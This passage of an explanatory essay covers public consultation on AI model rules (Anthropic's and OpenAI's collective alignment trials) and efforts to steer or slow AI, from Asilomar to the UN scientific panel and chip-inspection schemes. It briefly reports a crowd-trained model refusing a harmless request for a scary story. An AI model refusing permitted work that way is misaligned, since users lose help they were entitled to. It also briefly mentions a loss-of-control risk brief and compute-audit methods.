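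Some teams found that people they recruited online were more optimistic about AI, and most struggled to reach people with little access to digital technology. A team from Rappler, a news organisation in the Philippines, held some of its discussions in person, but speech recognition software worked poorly in several Filipino languages.

The programme provides some evidence that deliberation changes people's views. Two teams found that taking part in a session made people more likely to think the public could help guide AI behaviour. This doesn't show that participants had become better informed or had written better rules. Many teams also found that opinions changed often, sometimes from one day to the next. People may have been learning, or they may not have held firm views. To tell the difference, a team would need to compare participants with similar people who received the same information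 but didn't discuss it, and ask both groups for their views again weeks later.

### What OpenAI did with the public's answers

OpenAI then formed a team to collect public views itself. Its 2025 exercise tested the Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each looked at five to 20 requests to a chatbot, ranked four possible responses to each request, and explained their choices.

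OpenAI had participants rank responses and had a model rank the same responses according to the Model Spec. The participants agreed with the model about 80 percent of the time and disagreed with it most about the limits of acceptable speech, including political and sexual content. OpenAI's researchers, and in a parallel test an AI model, turned these disagreements into proposed changes, which then went to internal review.

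OwnYourAI, a company that sells AI services, gives examples of the resulting decisions in its summary *Collective alignment* (2025). LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports the same decisions.

| Subject | OpenAI's decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Political content for a broad audience | Adopted a clearer rule that allows it whatever the topic, politician or party | The old wording was ambiguous |
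| Political content tailored to particular people or groups | Refused to allow more of it | Risk of individual targeting on a large scale |
| Erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | Needs more research and safeguards |

The change OpenAI adopted clarified what it already allowed, and it did not at the time grant the two requests that would have loosened its rules in practice. OpenAI had a good argument for refusing tailored political content. Someone who ranks four responses to one request has no reason to think about a campaign that sends a different message to each of a million voters. However, the participants never got to consider that argument and change their minds. OpenAI concedes that it didn't check the final proposals with them.

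The 80 percent figure is a poor measure of how much influence the public had. Suppose the public and a company agree on 80 of 100 rules, and the company then adopts the public's position on two of the other 20. They now agree on 82 rules, which makes the company look responsive, but the public changed the company's position on only a tenth of the rules they disagreed about.

In January 2026, OpenAI's researchers returned to the same data in *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026). They published the criteria that participants had written or rated for each request, so that others could see why people preferred a response. Nearly 1,000 people, including 297 new participants, then ranked new responses to 140 of the requests. When two responses had different scores on the crowd's criteria, people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent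 by chance.

The criteria capture part of what people want, but some of them conflict. For a question about polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion called for leaving out religious commentary unless the user asked for it, while another called for explaining the Islamic context. A shorter version of the data removes these conflicts by keeping up to four compatible criteria, but Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that this version often reflects the dominant views. They also stress that the criteria belong to the participants, not to OpenAI, so the company made no promise to follow them.

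OpenAI's staff still control the Model Spec. The company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that any employee can propose a change and a group from across the company approves the final version. Public feedback is one of several things they consider.

### Small samples, steering and expertise

Critics can reasonably object that a thousand people are too few to represent everyone. A good sample of that size can be enough for a national survey, but a global one would have very few people from each country. About a third of OpenAI's participants lived in the United States, which left an average of fewer than 40 for each of the other 18 countries, and all participants had to read English.

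Who takes part can matter more than how many do. Anthropic's trial admitted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because earlier tests without this filter had attracted many poor responses. Huang and colleagues assumed the filter wouldn't bias the sample much. But it excluded people who had paid no attention to AI, even though AI will affect them too.

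Organisers can steer the result without meaning to. Anthropic's researchers wrote the first statements, decided which ones were relevant and reworded the winning statements. They limited their own influence by having two or three people do some of this work independently, and they published the data so others could check it. OpenAI chose the requests and the responses that people ranked. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* found that when the responses are too similar, rankings don't reveal the main ways people's values differ. OpenAI tried to avoid this by generating responses that represented different opinions, but it still decided which opinions to include.

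The developers of a Swiss language model gave the public a smaller role. They wrote a charter of 11 principles, based partly on Switzerland's tradition of direct democracy, and then asked residents in a survey whether they agreed with it (*Apertus*, 2025). Such a survey can show whether people find a set of rules acceptable, but not which rules they would have written themselves.

Anthropic's results partly support the objection about expertise. Participants approved a principle that favours responses showing that the model learns from mistakes. When asked whether it could learn new things, the resulting model replied "Absolutely!" and described itself as continuously improving. The other model answered, more accurately, that its knowledge didn't change with experience. Participants also favoured the "least scary" responses, and their model refused a user's request for a frightening story.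 They had voted on general rules without seeing how the rules would affect a model's behaviour, and Huang and colleagues recommend showing people examples of that behaviour in future.

Experts also miss things. For example, Anthropic's staff drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and established safety practices, but wrote no principle specifically about access for disabled people. Engineers also have no special authority on questions of values, such as how much a chatbot should defer to its user or whether it should joke about religion.

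### Which questions were open

The limits of these trials are clearest from who set the question and who could reject the answer.

| Trial | Who chose the question | Who could reject the answer | Which of the four questions was open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project | Anthropic | Part of "for whom" |
| OpenAI's grants, 2023 | OpenAI, or teams within its limits | OpenAI | "Whether at all", for some uses |
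| OpenAI's rankings, 2025 | OpenAI | OpenAI | "Whether at all", for some uses |
| Apertus, 2025 | The model's developers | The model's developers | None |
| OpenAI's criteria, 2026 | OpenAI | No decision was at stake | None |

The developers mostly asked people how a model should behave after they had already decided to build it. In these trials, they didn't ask the public whether to build a more capable model, how fast to do it, or whether the computing power would be better used for something else. When participants in Anthropic's trial went beyond the intended subject, the researchers sometimes removed their statements. For example, they removed one saying that AI should report illegal activity, because the model had no way to do so and a new principle wouldn't give it one. This was sensible for an experiment on constitutions, but it meant that the training method determined what the public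 could ask for.

The principle on disability is a partial exception because it concerns whom AI should serve. Participants raised it although none of the statements they started with mentioned disability. Some of OpenAI's questions for the grant teams are also partial exceptions. OpenAI asked in which cases, "if any", assistants should offer emotional support, and whether models should be allowed to identify a person's race or emotions from a picture. If the public said no and OpenAI agreed, it would drop a whole type of product from its plans. A rule about behaviour can therefore decide whether some uses exist, much like the EU's ban on software that reads employees' emotions.

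A citizens' assembly would suit the larger questions better than a vote on short statements, which would be a poor way to compare alternatives and their costs. Assembly members, usually chosen by lot, hear from experts and discuss the evidence, often over several days, before making recommendations. They could consider, for example, whether public money should go to a large general-purpose model or to several medical tools. To give them more power than the participants in these trials had, the government or company that commissioned the assembly would have to say in advance which recommendations it would be bound to follow.

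## Attempts to choose the overall direction of AI and of earlier technologies

A citizens' assembly could recommend building medical tools instead of a larger general-purpose model, but the recommendation would have an effect only if some institution could carry it out. Scientists, legislators and campaigners have tried to steer whole technologies before, with mixed results, and many people are now trying to steer AI.

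### Gene splicing, cloning and a congressional office

In July 1974 American biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is genetic material combined from different organisms. Berg's group worried that altered bacteria might escape and spread cancer or resistance to antibiotics. Laboratories largely complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed on how to resume the experiments. The more dangerous an experiment looked, the more tightly a laboratory would have to contain it, and the most dangerous ones would wait. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines based on this approach in 1976.

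The pause held because few laboratories could do the work and waiting some months did them little harm. The later guidelines held because most American laboratories in the field needed NIH money. Companies didn't have to follow the guidelines but generally did. The NIH relaxed them as experience made the danger look smaller. The organisers had kept biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people off the agenda, so Asilomar settled how to do the research safely and, briefly, how fast to do it, but not what purposes it should serve.

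After Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep in 1997, dozens of countries banned human reproductive cloning, and a Council of Europe protocol made a ban binding on the states that ratified it. Attempts to agree on a worldwide treaty failed because some governments also wanted to ban cloning embryos for medical research and others did not. In 2005 the United Nations General Assembly instead adopted a non-binding declaration, by 84 votes to 34. The United States still has no federal ban. Despite these gaps, nobody has produced credible evidence of a cloned child.

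Because the laws against human cloning are so patchy, weak demand is probably the main reason people haven't tried it more. Infertile couples had other treatments, and cloning was very unreliable, since Dolly was the only live birth from 277 reconstructed eggs. Anyone who claimed success would also have to submit to a DNA test. Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018, which lowered the technical barrier, but so far scientists have still held back from cloning humans. A norm like this can fail if one person badly wants to be first. In the same year, another Chinese scientist, He Jiankui, announced the first babies from gene-edited embryos, and a court later sent him to prison.

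The US Congress tried something broader in 1972, when it created the Office of Technology Assessment to study the likely effects of any technology. Twelve members of Congress, half from each party, oversaw it. The office produced about 750 reports, which usually set out options without choosing one, and it had no power to fund or stop anything. In 1988 it doubted that anyone could make the software for President Reagan's missile defence system dependable, but the programme continued. Republicans won both houses in 1994 and the next year ended the office's funding, which was about $22 million a year. Critics said it was slow and duplicated other agencies' work. Few people defended it, because hardly anyone outside Congress depended on it.

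| Condition | Recombinant DNA | Human cloning | Office of Technology Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few actors | Yes | Yes, at first | No, it covered every technology |
| Visible violations | Partly, because scientists publish | Yes, if anyone claims success | It set no rules |
| Weak demand | No, but the pause was short | Yes | No |
| Legal force | Conditions on public grants | Bans in many countries | None |
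| Result | Held, then the NIH relaxed the rules | Has held since 1997 | Closed in 1995 |

Three cases can't prove which condition matters most, though they suggest that frontier AI is a hard case. Violations would be fairly visible, because only a few companies can train the largest models and doing so takes enormous data centres. But demand is strong, and investors have put hundreds of billions of dollars into AI, whereas nobody had invested that much in human cloning.

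### Building the protection first

People who doubt that anyone can stop a technology sometimes try to change the order in which technologies arrive. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) describes a version in which governments might delay advanced AI, nanotechnology and synthetic biology while funding research on AI safety and biosafety. The paper acknowledges that countries may not coordinate well enough to do this. Speeding up protective technologies requires much less coordination, because one funder can pay for a vaccine or a better security tool without anyone else's agreement.

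Delaying advanced AI carries risks of its own, even if the technology is dangerous. The paper distinguishes step risk, the one-off danger of introducing a technology, from state risk, which builds up while the world stays as it is. Suppose a year of safety research lowers the step risk of AI by 1 percentage point, each further year lowers it by a fifth less than the year before, and each year of waiting adds 0.3 points of risk from other sources. The sixth year of delay removes 0.33 points, slightly more than it adds, but the seventh removes only 0.26. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but they show how the same person could favour a delay of several years and oppose one of a century.

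*Technology Speed Limits* (2026) gives two economic reasons for going slowly. Delay gives people time to learn whether a technology is harmful and to build safeguards. The paper assumes that harm is at least as hard to reduce once a technology operates on a large scale, so a year of preparation could achieve more before the technology spreads than after.

The opposite case appears in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which argues that faster science makes the world safer. Large organisations such as governments have the latest capabilities and use them for defence, while small groups that might attack lag behind. The ratio of defensive to offensive capability is then:

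defence / offence = (s / o) ÷ [(1 − x) / (1 + g)ᵀ + x]

Here s measures how much of the available science helps defence, o measures how much helps attack, g is the yearly growth of science, and T is the small groups' lag in years. x is the fraction of the missing capabilities that AI gives to small groups straight away.

If s equals o, the lag is 20 years and AI gives small groups no help, the ratio is 1.49 when science grows by 2 percent a year and 2.19 when it grows by 4 percent. The ratio rises because faster growth widens the gap between the latest science and what attackers can use. If AI closes half of this gap for small groups, the ratios fall to 1.20 and 1.37. If it closes the whole gap, the ratio is 1 at any growth rate, and defenders can gain only by changing the mix of s and o. As powerful AI spreads, this argument against slowing science therefore becomes an argument for differential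 development.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is pessimistic about protective technology. If attackers have access to advanced AI, defences have to work against every weapon of mass destruction, and some future technologies may be much easier to use for attack than to defend against. This is a good reason not to rely on protective technology alone, though a defence against some dangers is still worth having.

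Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency applies the idea in a programme called Safeguarded AI, for which it set aside £59 million. The programme originally aimed to build mathematical models of particular systems, such as an electricity grid. An AI would propose a way to run the grid, along with a proof that it stayed within safe limits, and separate software would check the proof before anyone used the proposal. The agency thus chose to support building AI whose actions people can check. Its £59 million equals less than 0.03 percent of one year's private AI investment in the United States, and no leading developer is known to have changed its main models because of the programme.

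### Publicly built models

Governments can also build general-purpose models themselves. In 2022 more than 1,000 researchers trained a model called BLOOM on a French public supercomputer, with a computing grant worth about €3 million. It handled 46 human languages, and anyone could download it. Apertus, the Swiss model whose developers surveyed residents about its charter, followed in 2025. Public universities and a national supercomputing centre built it, published the code and documented the training data.

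These projects had a measurable effect because they produced models that serve languages from which companies earn little. They changed who AI is built for more than what kind of AI is built, since both models are large language models of the same general kind as the commercial ones. Neither displaced the companies' leading products.

A memo from Uppsala University (2026) proposes doing this on a much larger scale. It argues that mid-sized economies must now either depend on foreign AI, whose owners could restrict it or withhold its best capabilities, or use less AI and fall behind. The memo's alternative is for these countries, which it calls "AI bridge powers", to pool their computing power, energy, talent and data and develop competitive frontier models together. They would gain control over the values in their models, but they would also enter the existing race, and in the race model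 of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, an extra team can make all the others less careful.

### Calls to prohibit or slow down

The best-known attempt to address whether superintelligence should be built at all is the statement that the Future of Life Institute launched on October 22, 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). Signatories want a prohibition on developing AI vastly more capable than people until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists early supporters as different as the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's national security adviser, Susan Rice. CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counted over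 50,000 signatures soon after the launch, and the Future of Life Institute later listed 134,015.

The statement has no legal force, and it doesn't name anyone to judge whether scientists agree or the public has consented. No leading developer has given up its plans because of it. More than 30,000 people signed the institute's March 2023 call for a six-month pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, but no leading developer paused.

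Legislators have been more responsive. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reports bills in both the United States and Britain. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, describes the American one, which Sanders introduced with Representative Greg Casar in September:

1. It would permanently ban superintelligence.
2. It would pause development of the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules.
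3. Developers would then need federal approval before deploying advanced systems.
4. Some violations would carry up to 20 years in prison.

The bill defines superintelligence as AI that exceeds human cognitive ability, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The first part would be hard to apply. General-purpose models have already solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades, but they don't surpass people at everything, and a court would have to decide how much is enough to meet the definition. Before the November elections, Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. Any new version would still need the signature of a president who opposes slowing AI development.

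In late July 2026, more than 1,200 AI company staff made a weaker request in "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, stresses that they didn't ask any company to slow down now. The signatories included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* later put the total at over 1,300. The signatories didn't say when anyone should use the tools, which is probably why so many people from rival companies could sign.

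In September 2025 a fourth appeal, Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that AI must not cross. Its organisers say that more than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations support it. Governments signed two major declarations on AI in the autumn of 2026, and neither contains such limits.

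### The United Nations and its members

The UN has come closest to creating a body that looks at AI as a whole. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a scientific panel and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance (UN General Assembly, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, 2025). The panel's 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. They publish one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year, plus shorter briefs. Each dialogue lasts up to two days. The panel and the dialogue both exclude military AI. Neither has its own budget, so they depend on existing UN resources and voluntary donations.

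The Assembly appointed the members by 117 votes to two, from more than 2,600 candidates, as Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports. The members released a preliminary report on July 1, 2026. It covers seven areas, including the economy, human rights, the environment and "individual flourishing", a far wider range than any company's safety framework covers. The United Nations (2026) summarises the report's central problem in terms much like Collingridge's: governments need evidence before they act, but by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late.

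Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, says in ITU's *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities* that "concentrated commercial and geopolitical interests are largely dictating the speed and direction" of AI. According to the United Nations (2026), António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, warned at the report's launch that governments and people would have less say the longer AI advanced without shared rules.

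The first dialogue followed in Geneva a week later. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports delegations from 163 countries and over 3,000 participants. The dialogue produced a summary of the discussions, which included calls for more computing power and skills in developing countries. Lacina Koné of the intergovernmental alliance Smart Africa came close to asking what AI is for when he said that people want better jobs, health, education and public services, not better AI. Nobody was assigned to make a decision based on his remark.

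The panel's first thematic brief, in September, was narrower. It examined the Hugging Face break-in and concluded that stopping one incident doesn't show that people can control more capable agents. The United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) adds that the panel was not predicting a severe loss of control. The subject was urgent, but it returned the panel's attention to how safely companies build agents rather than whether they should build them.

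Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They asked companies for compulsory testing before release. They also asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model crosses a dangerous threshold. The United States and China did not sign.

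Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) followed on November 9, signed by nine governments and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The developers promised to build ways to shut down their models, even during training, and the governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. All the signatories start from a shared interest in building advanced AI that is "widely available to all", so they had already decided to build it before making these commitments.

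States discuss military AI under a UN convention on conventional weapons. Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that ministers and UN officials wanted talks on a binding agreement to begin there in November. The talks ended badly for campaigners, and the institute declared in *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) that "we must take the issue elsewhere". The convention works by consensus, so a single state can block a treaty. Opponents of landmines left the same forum in the 1990s and secured a ban in 1997, but the United States, Russia and China never joined the ban, and five European countries near Russia have recently withdrawn from it.

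| Attempt | Money or supporters | Legal force | Which of the four questions | Known effect on what people build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded AI | £59 million | Research contracts | What to build | Research only |
| BLOOM and Apertus | About €3 million in computing for BLOOM | None over other developers | For whom | Two sets of public models |
| Superintelligence statement | 134,015 signatures | None | Whether at all | None |
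| Sanders and Casar's bill | Two lead sponsors | Binding if it became law | Whether at all, how fast | None |
| Pacing the Frontier | Over 1,300 signatories | None | How fast | None |
| Red lines call | Over 300 people, 90 organisations | None | Whether at all, for some uses | None |
| UN panel and dialogue | 40 experts, 163 delegations | Advice only | Any, for civilian AI | None |
| Call for Control | 22 leaders | None | None directly | None |
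| Paris Declaration | Nine governments, nine companies | None | None directly | Too early to tell |

The government action with the clearest effect in 2026 relied on an older law not written to steer AI. Nolan reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with American export controls. OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers after officials judged its capabilities similar to those of Anthropic's models. All three models already existed, so the action affected who could use them and when. It still shows that a government with legal force, even one that says it opposes regulation, can hold back a leading product within weeks.

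### An atomic agency for AI

Several people have proposed giving an international body comparable force. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) models one such proposal on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. National regulators would assess the risks of a large training run before it started, and developers might eventually need their approval to begin. An International AI Agency would check that each country's regulator did its job, and countries that failed the check could not import advanced chips. The United States and its allies would carry out the largest training runs together, in a public-private project that he thinks would be safer and more legitimate than one run by a single company or state.

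This plan covers how fast AI is developed and whether it is developed at all, and it offers countries a benefit in return for complying. The joint project could also decide what to build. Belfield expects the institutions to take years or decades to establish, which is a serious weakness because developers already use AI to speed up their own research.

### Rivals, inspectors and purposes

Rivalry between states is the obstacle that politicians mention most. At the UN in September, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI (Aguirre, *Statement*, 2026). Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* found the two leading countries moving further apart. Companies face the same problem on a smaller scale. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that none feels able to slow down alone. It adds that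 roughly 40 percent of the American stock market is now tied to expectations about AI, so a slowdown would hurt many people who have never used AI.

Sanders answers that Ronald Reagan negotiated a nuclear treaty with the Soviet Union, which he trusted no more than Trump trusts China. The comparison is fair in that enemies can agree when each fears the outcome of the race. It works less well for the economic side of AI, because neither superpower expected its missiles to bring medical advances or raise national income, and so each lost little by giving some up.

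Arms treaties also depended on inspection. Belfield argues that AI is in some ways easier to inspect than nuclear technology, because between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the sensitive nuclear goods, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies. Chip inspection could work like this:

1. Every advanced chip gets a unique number in a shared register.
2. Data centres send auditors anonymised reports of how busy their chips are.
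3. Auditors send a cryptographic puzzle to chips chosen at random. A chip that answers late may be working on an undeclared training run.
4. Inspectors visit to check that the chips are where the register places them and that nobody has tampered with them.

If a data centre secretly used a tenth of its chips and every busy chip failed the puzzle, an auditor who tested 50 of the centre's chips at random would have a 99.5 percent chance of catching at least one (1 − 0.9⁵⁰). The auditor would not learn what the chips were calculating, which protects trade secrets but also limits what the treaty could control. Chip counts can enforce a speed limit or a ban on very large training runs, but they can't show whether the chips are training a model to design drugs or one to watch dissidents. Belfield admits that the plan would also be much less effective if developers found ways to train powerful models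 with far less computing power, or to spread the training over many sites.

Disagreement about goals may be harder to solve than either of these, because better technology won't help. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" disagree with each other. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Rome Declaration for an Unarmed and Disarming Peace* (2026) calls for AI applications that "serve human wellbeing" and for restraint in the most destabilising ones. Hardly anyone would object to these aims in general, but people would disagree about whether a specific application, such as a companion chatbot, serves wellbeing.

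The usual answer is to agree only on what to exclude. Aguirre wants to halt AI that improves itself and keep controllable tools that help with science and medicine, and people could accept that without sharing his views on work or religion. The history of cloning partly supports this approach. Governments with very different beliefs all rejected cloning babies, but their treaty collapsed over medical research, where their aims differed. A ban on superintelligence would affect medical research from the start, since many people hope that very capable AI will find cures.

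### When the steering body is wrong

The general case against steering is that no planner knows enough to pick a good path. In an extreme example, Soviet leaders in 1948 made the theories of the agronomist Trofim Lysenko official doctrine and suppressed genetics, which they considered bourgeois. Soviet biologists could not properly return to the subject until the mid-1960s. Other countries continued to study genetics, so the world lost little knowledge. A single worldwide authority over AI could make a similar error, with nobody outside its control to expose it.

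A steering body can also fall under the influence of the people it is supposed to control. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) alleges that the UN panel has close ties to donors who financed the AI companies it has assessed. Such ties don't show that the panel's findings are biased, and its brief on the break-in was critical of OpenAI. Influence could be less visible, affecting which subjects the panel chooses to study. But there is little to gain from influencing a panel that can only give advice, and an agency that approved training runs would attract far more lobbying. The companies with the most expertise would help to write its standards, as Sam Altman says OpenAI helped to word the "Pacing the Frontier" statement, and they could afford to meet requirements that would keep a new rival out.

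Governments can misuse these powers too. Nolan describes the American restrictions of summer 2026 as having few rules and little transparency. An official who can suspend a model for security reasons could also suspend one because its developer had displeased the president.

The General Assembly built some protection into its panel. Members must disclose financial and personal conflicts of interest, no more than two can share a nationality or an employer, and the Assembly can decide at its 82nd session, which opens in September 2027, whether the panel should continue. A licensing agency could have the same rules, along with a right of appeal to the courts. It could be allowed to refuse dangerous projects but not to pick the winning one, which would leave developers free to try different paths. An expiry date would probably work less well for a licensing agency than for an advisory panel.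 The Office of Technology Assessment was easy to close because few people depended on it, whereas companies with licences would have good reason to defend the agency that kept their competitors out.
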